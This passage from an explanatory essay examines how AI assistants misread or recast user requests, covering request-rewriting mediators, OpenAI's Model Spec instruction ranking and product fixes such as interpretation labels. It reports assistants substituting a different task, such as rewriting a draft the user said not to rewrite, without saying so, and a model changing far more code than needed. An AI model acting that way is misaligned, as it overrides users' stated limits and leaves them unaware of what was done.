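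The larger worry is that the mediator could recast the request. It is instructed to write the new request "exactly as if it came directly from the User". If it turned the bus question into "Please improve my article so that it answers the main objections," the assistant would do that well, but the user's ban on a rewrite would be lost, as it would be in a system that swaps each message for a standard instruction. An auditor who compared the reply with the request that reached the assistant would find no mismatch.

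One of the learned rules requires the mediator to leave the core question unchanged. This is a sensible protection in mathematics problems, where the question usually comes at the end and is easy to identify, but it is less dependable when a request could be read as asking either of two questions. The experiment provides no evidence on this because Liu and colleagues excluded open-ended tasks, such as summarising, where scores were too noisy to interpret. A safer design would send the assistant both versions and show the user the rewritten one, though this would mean a little more reading.

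### What OpenAI's rules require

Developers can also write down how an assistant should treat a request, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does for the models behind ChatGPT. The October 2025 version requires the assistant to respect both the wording of an instruction and the intent behind it, consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask questions where appropriate. It illustrates the risk of misreading a request with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. OpenAI has since revised the document, and *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced new principles for users aged 13 to 17 that December.

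OpenAI's rules rank instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's own come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. At the bottom are guidelines, which context alone can override. A habit of polishing drafts could be a guideline at most, so a user's "don't rewrite it" clearly overrides it. But if a company sells a writing app and instructs the model always to return edited text, that instruction would seem to override the user's, and the user may not know it exists.

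The disclosure rules require the assistant to say explicitly when it can't fulfil an instruction and then to follow the remaining ones. This covers the chatbot that can't draw a graph, but it fits the bus draft less well, because the assistant could have listed the objections. The rules also let the assistant set aside an instruction that it suspects is mistaken. That exception could apply to the model that took "this is not the Tower of Hanoi" for a typing error, though the document refers to a separate section on the letter and spirit of instructions for such cases.

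In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, stating assumptions and asking questions was only a guideline, according to thezvi's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. "Avoid overstepping" ranked higher, as a default that only an explicit instruction could override. That order suits a user who wants a small repair and no discussion, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to know how the assistant interpreted the request.

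A written rule is evidence of what a company wants, but OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document that contains its rules. In the bug-fixing tests, GPT-5.5 changed far more code than it needed to, although the prompt was loosely worded. OpenAI has started to collect difficult prompts that test how well its models follow each principle. For recasting, the useful measure would be how often a model that substitutes a different task tells the user, tested on requests where the user has ruled something out.

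### Changes to the product

Some remedies work even if the model doesn't improve. Suppose a writing assistant displays the task it has started above each reply, next to a button marked "Not what I asked". The user with the bus draft sees "Rewriting your draft" while the text is still appearing and presses the button. The product stops the rewrite and offers two other readings, "Find unanswered objections" and "Give general feedback", with a box for anything else. She picks the first and gets her list. She loses a few seconds but doesn't have to compare her draft with a rewrite line by line.

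Like any stated interpretation, the label could be wrong and mislead her. Zheng and colleagues warn of a similar risk, that marking a topic as covered may convince users that it needs no further checking. They suggest that the system show which requirements it has checked and which parts of its reply rest on assumptions. It should also, they suggest, run extra checks on the topics it asked about, since users check those least carefully.

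The box for anything else is most useful to people whose request fits none of the named options, but only if it passes their words to the model unaltered. If it returns them to the same menu, or files the request under "other" and runs the default anyway, it is just another residual category. Developers could also read a sample of what people type there. Each entry would come from someone who had rejected an interpretation of their request and then explained what they meant, which ordinary conversation logs lack.

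Extra options also have drawbacks. When Yang and Wang gave models a clearer way to report flawed problems, some solved fewer of the problems without flaws. Similarly, users who understood a reply but disliked it might press a button meant for rejecting the assistant's interpretation of their request.

Products could also show users what the assistant can't do before they send a request. If a chatbot has no calculator, a user who wants a sum would learn that from a short notice beside the text box instead of getting a Python script in reply. Users probably wouldn't read a long list of limits, so the notice should appear only when they start to type a request that the assistant can't carry out. Users who see the notice might ask for something else or leave, and WildChat's logs wouldn't show which. To find out, a company could show the notice to half of its users and count how many in each half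 come back with a request the assistant can handle.
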